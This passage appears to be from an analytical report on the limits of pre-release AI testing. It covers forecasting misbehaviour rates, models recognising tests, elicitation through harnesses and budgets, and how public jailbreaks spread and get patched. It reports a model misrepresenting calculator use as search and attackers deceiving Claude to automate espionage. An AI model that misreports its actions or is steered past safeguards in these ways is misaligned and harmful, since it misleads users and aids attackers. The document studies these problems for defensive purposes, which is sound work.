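Overall, assuming that nothing would change did about as well as the simulation, and the researchers found no advantage for the simulation in their planned statistical test. Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes, which matter most for a launch decision. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and a forecast of no change will inevitably do badly on cases chosen because they changed. Forecast and actual rates were highly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but assuming no change would probably give a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

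The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated system and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error from using the previous model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users' habits had therefore changed fairly little from one model to the next.

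The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did better. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that the audit would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fault, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about.

Using real conversations in testing also reduces the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged nearly 100% of traditional tests, 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

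Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely repeat a task that changes files or contacts live services. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier responses, a model used to tell simulated sessions from real ones did no better than guessing. OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and reports that it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But those tasks came from its own employees, whose work may differ a good deal from what customers ask agents to do.

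### What replayed conversations leave out

Privacy limits which conversations OpenAI can use. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and included only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Enterprise customers and outside developers. If people discuss their most sensitive problems in temporary chats, the sample contains too few of those problems.

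Outsiders can't get these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat as a substitute, although its conversations are two to three years old. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, surprisingly close to the 1.75 for recent private data. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work, so an outside auditor who relied on it would know least about agentic use, which is growing in importance.

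Even recent traffic shows only what people did with the previous model. Users give a more capable model harder tasks, and a new product can attract uses nobody had tried. The results for GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 come from a series of similar models and don't show how well the method would work after a larger change.

The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several, but a single-reply simulation could still miss harm that develops as a user and a model respond to each other. It would probably have reproduced the flattery in GPT-4o's individual answers, though someone would still have had to design a grader for sycophancy or run an audit that identified it as a fault.

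OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Messages from serious criminals may be much rarer than that, and these people have good reason not to share their data with OpenAI.

### Which errors matter for which harms

For common harms, such as flattery, false claims about completed work or bad medical advice, the mix of test prompts matters a great deal because the number of people affected depends directly on the average rate. At GPT-5.4's forecast rate of calculator hacking, 100 million replies would include 1,700 cases, while at the actual rate they would include 35,200. A developer can reduce this kind of forecasting error by testing on recent, representative conversations and measuring a wide range of behaviors.

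A representative sample is the wrong way to test for rare and severe harms. Suppose one conversation in ten million comes from someone who wants help with a weapon, and the safeguards fail on half of those requests. The overall failure rate is one in 20 million, so a test on a million random conversations has only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure. If the safeguards failed on one such request in a thousand instead, the test result would almost certainly be the same. To tell these failure rates apart, testers have to write such requests themselves and include far more of them than real traffic does.

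Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias. The correction requires an estimate of how common those conversations are, and nobody has a good estimate for serious misuse. A developer can choose its safeguards without that estimate, and for this purpose it matters more whether the people or programs playing the attacker are as skilled, patient and careful with their wording as a real attacker. A test full of blunt requests from cooperative simulated users can be unrealistic even if every request is about weapons.

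## Do users find abilities that testers missed?

Even with perfectly realistic prompts, a test measures a model only in the setup the testers gave it. Someone may later find a better way to use the same model and get it to do things it couldn't do in the tests. This isn't a jailbreak, because the model may have failed at the task in testing without ever refusing it.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed many such improvements.

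### Four ways to get more from a model

The best-known improvement in prompting came after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Language models were then bad at problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. In 2022, Wei and colleagues put a few problems with worked solutions into the prompt, and large models then reasoned through new problems in the same way. Wei's method required no further training, so anyone who could write a prompt could use it.

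Tools and surrounding software let a model do things it couldn't do with a prompt alone. AutoGPT, for example, made GPT-4 divide a goal into smaller tasks, store them in memory and work through them. It was the most popular new project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. Later that year, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and got it to synthesise several chemicals.

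Users can also apply more computation to a task by letting the model work longer, or by having it write many answers and picking the best. Finally, they can train the model further on examples of the task if its weights are open or its developer allows it.

To compare such different methods, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training a plain model would need to match the improved one. If a model trained with an amount of computing C performs as well with the new method as a plain model trained with C′, then:

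compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

On two sets of maths problems, for example, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. Both sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about nine times as much computing, and the gain from prompting is about 9. The table gives one example of each kind of improvement, except for tools and software, which has two.

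| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Software that explores and revises many attempts | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
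| Writing 100 answers and choosing the best | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods in the review gained more than 5, and their training cost was less than 1% of the original. Many organisations that could not afford to train a leading model can therefore afford to improve one.

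These figures likely overstate what a typical new trick achieves. Davidson and colleagues took the results from the papers that introduced the methods instead of running their own experiments, and those researchers had every reason to test their methods where they worked best. The gains also varied widely between tasks. For example, the model with the calculator and search engine also had a translation tool, but didn't get noticeably better at translating. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for step-by-step prompting with newer models, they found smaller gains.

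Developers also adopt prompting methods that work. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so they think step by step without being asked.

### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a measurement on a fixed model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly, so OpenAI examined the harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves.

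The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long, instead of dropping old material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

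OpenAI published this on 29 July 2026, less than a month after the model's release. However, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex had used both settings from the start, so their users already had a better setup than the outside test.

OpenAI obviously wanted a higher score, but the organisation behind the benchmark later found a similar effect itself. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on both, with different amounts of reasoning:

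| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

A tester with only the Standard harness could have tried every effort level and concluded that Astra's limit was about 63%. With the other harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort level, for less money, so spending more wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem.

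ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so they show how much a setup can matter but not how long people take to find a good one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The comparable score for Astra is 62.7%. The Next Web had made the same mismatched comparison in its own launch coverage.

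### Larger budgets

The amount of computation a model can use greatly affects its performance on cybersecurity tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing company Irregular let models use many more tokens than evaluators normally allow. They found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million.

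AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50%.

An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, testing a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000, while an attacker pays only for the task he wants done. Open-weight models can be even cheaper. According to The Decoder, a test with 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

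Larger budgets may help less elsewhere. According to AISI, the research organisation METR found signs that the pattern doesn't hold for all software engineering. ARC Prize says on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that the benefit of more reasoning time typically levels off.

### The network that was supposed to last the year

AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026, almost three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no deliberately planted weakness. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

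On AISI's hardened cyber range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments and built their own tools, and AISI hadn't seen this behavior in its earlier simulations.

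This looks like an important ability that the tests before Astra's release missed, but AISI's evaluation used different targets from Irregular's and was easier than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's evaluation, a fault in a router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's protections for technical reasons, and nobody was defending the network.

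Pre-release testing worked for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own tests showed that the model was extremely capable. SecurityWeek reports that before the release it got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits, found two unknown vulnerabilities by itself and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI therefore rated it Critical for cybersecurity. AISI added evidence that Astra could carry out a whole attack on a network, though this came from a new test rather than a new way of using the model. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested the model between 10 and 13 November, just before its release.

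AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reports. Better software, a larger budget or a human guide could make the models more effective. That description is reasonable for networks like Zero Energy, although 11 successes in 11 runs would be consistent with a true success rate of about 76%. The results aren't a floor for attacks on real companies, because AISI disabled the safeguards that the public faces. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test doesn't show whether a model could evade a capable security team.

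### Who makes the discoveries

In most of these cases, professionals found the better setup. Researchers published step-by-step prompting, OpenAI corrected the harness, and AISI and Irregular raised the budgets. Professional testers can also run a model for days with its safeguards off, so they often see more of its abilities than its users do.

Outsiders build useful software around models. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place in a mid-year contest to Tufa Labs, whose software had a small open-weight model play the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing and running Python code. OwnYourAI's *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* describes opening AI tracks at two hacking competitions to anyone, as an alternative to relying on in-house teams. To show that a crowd gets better results from a model than professionals do, organisers would have to give both groups the same model, tasks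 and budget.

Users seldom make such comparisons, so their claims are hard to trust. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks of a certain kind, and 20 people each try a different useless trick on ten of them. There is about a two-thirds chance that at least one person will see the model solve eight or more and conclude that the trick works. That person is also the most likely to post about it. Users who try a new prompt in the same week that the developer updates the model also can't tell which change made the difference.

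Even a real improvement may not extend to the tasks that matter. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes how the consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine leading models. Every model did almost perfectly against a flaw the testers had planted but scored zero against a genuine unknown flaw in a large software library.

### What a capability result should record

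The result "Astra scores 62.7%" is of little use without the name of the harness. A report on a model's abilities should describe the prompts, tools and surrounding software, what the model could remember, and which safeguards were on. If testers change one of these at a time, they can also find out which one changed the result. The US Department of Energy has a tool called Stormbreaker for controlled experiments of this kind.

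The report should also give the budget. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and money. For example, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's own February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit". That limit is a twentieth of the budget in AISI's study with Irregular. It also helps to know whether the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens.

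Testers need to record the date and the exact version they tested because several versions of a model can share a name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts, while an earlier version completed it in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

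A developer can also allow for methods that nobody has found yet. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means introducing protections before a model reaches the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. A more limited test requires a larger buffer. In AISI's example, a developer that considered a 30% success rate dangerous but tested with only 2 million tokens would have to act when the model scored 5%.

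## Are millions of casual users the adversary that matters for catastrophic misuse?

Almost no chatbot users want to cause a catastrophe, and most of those who do lack the ability. If a few dozen of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would seriously try to make a biological weapon, counting the rest as attackers greatly overstates the threat. This objection is mostly right about deliberate attacks that could kill a great many people, but casual users can still help the dangerous few by finding jailbreaks and publishing them.

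### The misuse chain

For a model to contribute to a catastrophe of this kind, someone has to want one and have enough skill and materials for the model's help to matter. They also have to get past the safeguards before the developer stops them, and then succeed because of what the model told them. The expected number of extra catastrophes in a year is therefore:

N × i × s × g × u

N is the number of users, i the share who would seriously try, s the share of those with enough skill and materials, and g the share of those who get past the safeguards in time. The last factor, u, is uplift, which here means how much the model increases an attacker's chance of success.

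In the table, N is 1.2 billion and i is one in ten million, so every row starts with 120 would-be attackers. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Skill and materials | Past the safeguards | Uplift | Extra catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's assumptions | 1% | 10% | 1 point | One in about 830 years |
| Someone publishes a good jailbreak | 1% | 90% | 1 point | One in about 93 years |
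| The model is much better at helping novices | 10% | 10% | 5 points | One in about 17 years |
| Both | 10% | 90% | 5 points | One in about 2 years |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 450 with the same number of users. Adding users also doesn't necessarily add attackers. If 100 million people join to get help with homework, N rises, i falls, and there are still 120 would-be attackers.

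In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) made a more careful calculation of this kind for GovAI, a research organisation. He considered only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and based his estimates on past cases, interviews and forecasts. He compared the present with a future in which AI coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack, and no further protections are in place.

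| Group | People | Could make a virus, now / with AI | Would try in a given year, now / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% / 40% | 0.3 / 0.3 per million |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% / 11% | 0.03 / 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% / 1% | 0.01 / 0.02 per million |

Multiplying across each row gives the expected number of capable people who try each year, before allowing for those who get caught. At present the total is about 0.017, and more than half comes from the biologists, who are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the table. With AI the total is about 0.19, and the biologists' share falls to roughly a tenth. If AI helped only the biologists, the total would be 0.026. Almost all the added risk therefore comes from people with less training who couldn't do the work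 today.

After allowing for people who get caught and attacks that fail to spread, Righetti estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% now and 1.0% with AI. His 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%, overlap a great deal. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its final percentages.

Some people doubt that AI helps novices this much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence then available didn't support the popular concerns, and recommended studying every stage of developing and using a biological agent, not only the model. That was a fair reading in 2024, but the models and the evidence have changed since.

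### Finding, publishing and using a jailbreak

Different people can find a jailbreak, publish it and use it for harm. The sceptic assumes the attacker has to find one without help, but a hobbyist who wouldn't hurt anyone can find and publish it, and then the attacker only has to copy it. In the invented example, this raises the share of would-be attackers who get past the safeguards from 10% to 90%, while the number of would-be attackers stays the same.

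Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a criminal network that divided the work among three groups. "Creators" built tools for getting past the safeguards of AI services, including Microsoft's own. "Providers" adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often with different levels of service and payment. "Users" then made abusive sexual images, often of celebrities. The network accessed the services with customers' login details it had found exposed online. Microsoft has accused people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam of running it. These people all knew they were breaking the rules, whereas a hobbyist may supply an attacker without knowing it.

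Disclosing a vulnerability in ordinary software can greatly increase attacks on it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers were using before anyone disclosed them. Those early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. A few capable attackers had therefore managed without publication.

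However, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that many software flaws with public attack code are never exploited, and that many attacks rely on unpublished code. Likewise, counting public jailbreaks measures how many are available, not how much harm people do with them.

### How long public jailbreaks keep working

The fullest study of how people share jailbreaks, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covers ChatGPT's first year. It identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts collected from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets. These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

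Most of the jailbreaks didn't spread far. Shen and colleagues sorted them into 131 families of similar prompts, and about 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger families each involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread and adapt the prompts that work, while the others soon disappear. If so, the crowd also tests jailbreaks, and a later attacker can start with the ones others have found reliable.

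Some groups tried to keep their methods private. Members of one Discord community asked each other not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Their family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Five jailbreaks worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. The researchers ran these tests on fixed versions of the models from March 2023, so the results don't show that the oldest jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT all that time. When they tested a ChatGPT version from November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But they easily got around the fix by changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, which raised the success rate from 48% to 86%.

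*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on one of the same websites to simulate which jailbreaks people would choose each day, and found that one jailbreak after another came to dominate use. The simulation assumes that people follow trends and use whatever works, so it is weak evidence of how long each jailbreak actually lasted.

The evidence on newer models is thin and mixed. In 0DIN's tests of successive Claude models, most known jailbreaks still worked on one release and nearly all of them failed on the next, although the test of that later release ended early. Timm and colleagues found that public material was still enough to break the models that had weaker safeguards.

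Developers also leave some weaknesses open. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review, reports that the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a simple way to get Claude to attack computer networks. The method still worked weeks later. Blocking it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

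How much a short-lived jailbreak helps depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants one answer can wait for a working jailbreak, even if one is available for only three months of the year. A person who needs help throughout a year-long project may lose access partway through. They could switch to an open-weight model, whose refusals free tools can now remove with very little effort, according to the same article. In the chain, g would then be close to 100%, and the risk would depend on how much less the open-weight model could help.

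### Why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks

Anthropic describes narrow jailbreaks as depending on the details of a particular question. A weapons project has many steps, so an attacker with only narrow jailbreaks would have to find a new one at almost every step.

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 50 questions that the safeguards block, and finding a narrow jailbreak for each takes two hours and carries a 5% risk of a ban. The attacker would need 100 hours and have about an 8% chance of finishing without a ban. AISI's testers needed six hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If a hobbyist finds and publishes a universal jailbreak, the attacker avoids both the search and the risk of a ban during it, although the attacker's own questions may still attract attention.

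Universal jailbreaks are also much easier to pass on. A bioterrorist has no use for the description of a petrol bomb that a hobbyist got from a model, but could use the hobbyist's universal jailbreak to ask their own questions. This is the main way harmless people's searches for jailbreaks could contribute to a catastrophe, and it gives developers good reason to pay more for universal jailbreaks than for individual forbidden answers.

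### The jailbreak tax

Getting an answer is only useful if the answer is right, and some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this loss as:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

Instructions for a real weapon are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. One model with 70 billion parameters normally solved 94% of the school problems, but under the most damaging jailbreak only about 8% of the answers it gave were correct. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, and how often a jailbreak got answers didn't predict how good they were. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

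A year later, Anthropic's researchers got a more worrying result with newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mostly biological questions. The jailbreaks lowered performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with the most reasoning time. Many of the jailbreaks disguise requests in code, and the stronger models were better at working out the hidden question.

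That average includes many jailbreaks that an attacker couldn't use, because Anthropic's classifiers stop them. The researchers also tried each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology requests on three models protected by classifiers:

| Jailbreak | Requests that got past the classifier | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The closest competitor | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
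| Complex codes | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Close to none | Varied |

The best attack was therefore also one of the least damaging, reducing Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. But it requires a deliberate, automated search against the classifier, which Zhu and colleagues associate with well-resourced attackers. Their results suggest that most people who try a code or a role-play will either fail or get worse answers.

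Small losses in accuracy from a jailbreak can compound over a long project. If a model is right 95% of the time and a project needs 20 correct answers in a row, the chance of getting them all is 36%. A 2% relative loss in accuracy lowers this to 24%, a 7.7% loss to 7%, and a 33.1% loss to about one in 9,000. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the attacker can't recognise or correct them. An expert can often do both, so this "jailbreak tax" protects mainly against novices.

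These were multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than a real project and may be easier to answer. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making models less capable, and their results for the best attack support that advice.

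### Can a model turn a novice into a biologist?

Even perfect answers from a model don't give a person hands-on experience. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts think AI uplift is hard to measure because of uncertain biological data and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested uplift directly. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that simulate making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

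Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models seemed to help with some of the work. In the model group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and the model group did so about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

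This is better evidence about mid-2025 models than any score on a biology exam, and it supports the sceptics. If the models had made novices nearly as capable as trained biologists, far more than four people would have finished.

The trial doesn't rule out a dangerous amount of uplift, though. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the main result, the 95% range extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or roughly 17%. That would be an increase of more than ten percentage points, about as large as the one in Righetti's scenario. The two increases aren't directly comparable, because the trial's tasks were simpler than making an influenza virus from scratch.

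The result is even less informative about the models of 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and the study included no later models. Participants struggled most to get useful help with a task involving DNA sequences, where the models often gave wrong answers. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools designed for biology make far fewer such errors. Participants may also have missed some of the available help, since 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture.

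But a better model wouldn't remove every obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone do laboratory work teaches things that text can't. Participants were also given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so a real novice would face difficulties that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

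### What a skilled group did with Claude

A few months after the trial, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described suspicious activity by a much more capable group, which the company had detected in mid-September 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They succeeded in some cases, and Anthropic later banned their accounts.

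Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. The group got past the safeguards by deceiving Claude about the purpose of the work. The 80% to 90% figure comes from Anthropic, because outsiders can't examine the group's conversations with Claude.

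This group already had the intent and the skill, and it got past the safeguards without needing a universal jailbreak from a hobbyist. The model mainly helped by doing most of the work, which let the group attack many targets with little human effort. Ten million more casual Claude users would have made no difference to these attacks.

Language models are also better suited to computer attacks than to laboratory work. An agent can run commands itself, so the user doesn't need manual skill, and a failed command often shows immediately that an answer was wrong. The campaign shows that skilled attackers can get substantial help from a model even when a trial with novices finds little effect, although it was espionage against a few dozen targets and far short of a catastrophe.

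### Which searchers matter for which harms

The attackers who matter most for catastrophic misuse are a small number of skilled people. A developer should compare its testers with a small team of experts who have months, money and automated tools, because such a team is more dangerous than a huge number of people experimenting for an hour. If models begin to give novices much more help, as in Righetti's scenario, people with moderate training will matter too, but the whole group will still be a tiny fraction of all users.

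Common harms, such as making an abusive image or following bad medical advice, take no rare skill. Many more people want to do the first, or might do the second by accident, than want to cause a catastrophe. If the number of users doubles and their habits stay the same, these harms will roughly double too.

Nearly all the users who look for faults are harmless, so treating the 1,200 hours a week in the earlier example as hours of attack would greatly overstate the danger. But if one of these hobbyists publishes a universal jailbreak for a model that can give novices real help with a weapon, any would-be attacker who finds it can use it.

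## Can monitoring, patching and limited access make up for what tests miss?

A published jailbreak helps attackers only until the developer blocks it. The developer of a hosted model can respond by banning accounts, retraining a classifier, restricting the riskiest functions or taking the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. For common harms, speed matters a great deal. A jailbreak that people use 200 times a day to make abusive images will be used 400 times if the fix takes two days and 12,000 times if it takes 60.

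### From the first sign to the fix

To patch a jailbreak, a developer has to notice it, decide how urgent it is, and build, test and deploy a fix. Any of these steps can cause a delay.

Developers learn of jailbreaks from their own monitoring or from other people. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how this works at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that employs some of them. Sangfor's system looks for conversations that differ unusually from its classifier's training data, and staff review a group of similar ones once it contains at least 30. The threshold keeps staff from wasting time on noise, but a jailbreak that one careful attacker uses ten times would never reach them this way. Sangfor has learned of new kinds of harmful content mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the classifier letting through requests for help with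 gambling.

Deciding what is urgent takes longer as reports multiply. *Expanding Transparency* says Google's bounty for software flaws now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. Anthropic is creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. OpenAI also has a round-the-clock response programme. But Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI's findings, then dispute how serious they are and set their own timetables for fixing them.

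Fixing a jailbreak can take hours or weeks. At Sangfor, staff spend about two hours confirming a threat. An automated system then needs about five hours to write training examples, three to check them and six to retrain the classifier. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs another round of training. It took 40 to 90 hours when people did most of the work. These figures don't include the time before anyone noticed the jailbreak. Some weaknesses have no quick fix. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that exploits one of the model's fundamental abilities.

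Testing a fix means checking that it stops close variants of the attack, such as a paraphrase or a translation, and that it doesn't affect harmless prompts that resemble the attack. *PatchBench* (2026) examines both for repairs to a model's internal activity, but the same checks apply to any fix. The developer also has to make sure that earlier fixes still work. Sangfor's system deploys a new classifier only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

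Deployment is usually the quickest step because users of a hosted model don't have to install anything. It can take longer when other companies also sell access. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but Anthropic said only that it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

### Blocking a whole family of attacks

If a fix blocks only the exact prompt someone reported, attackers can get around it by changing a few words. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a single example.

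Researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each protected by a classifier that checked incoming prompts. From one successful example of each kind, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained the classifier on these imitations and harmless conversations.

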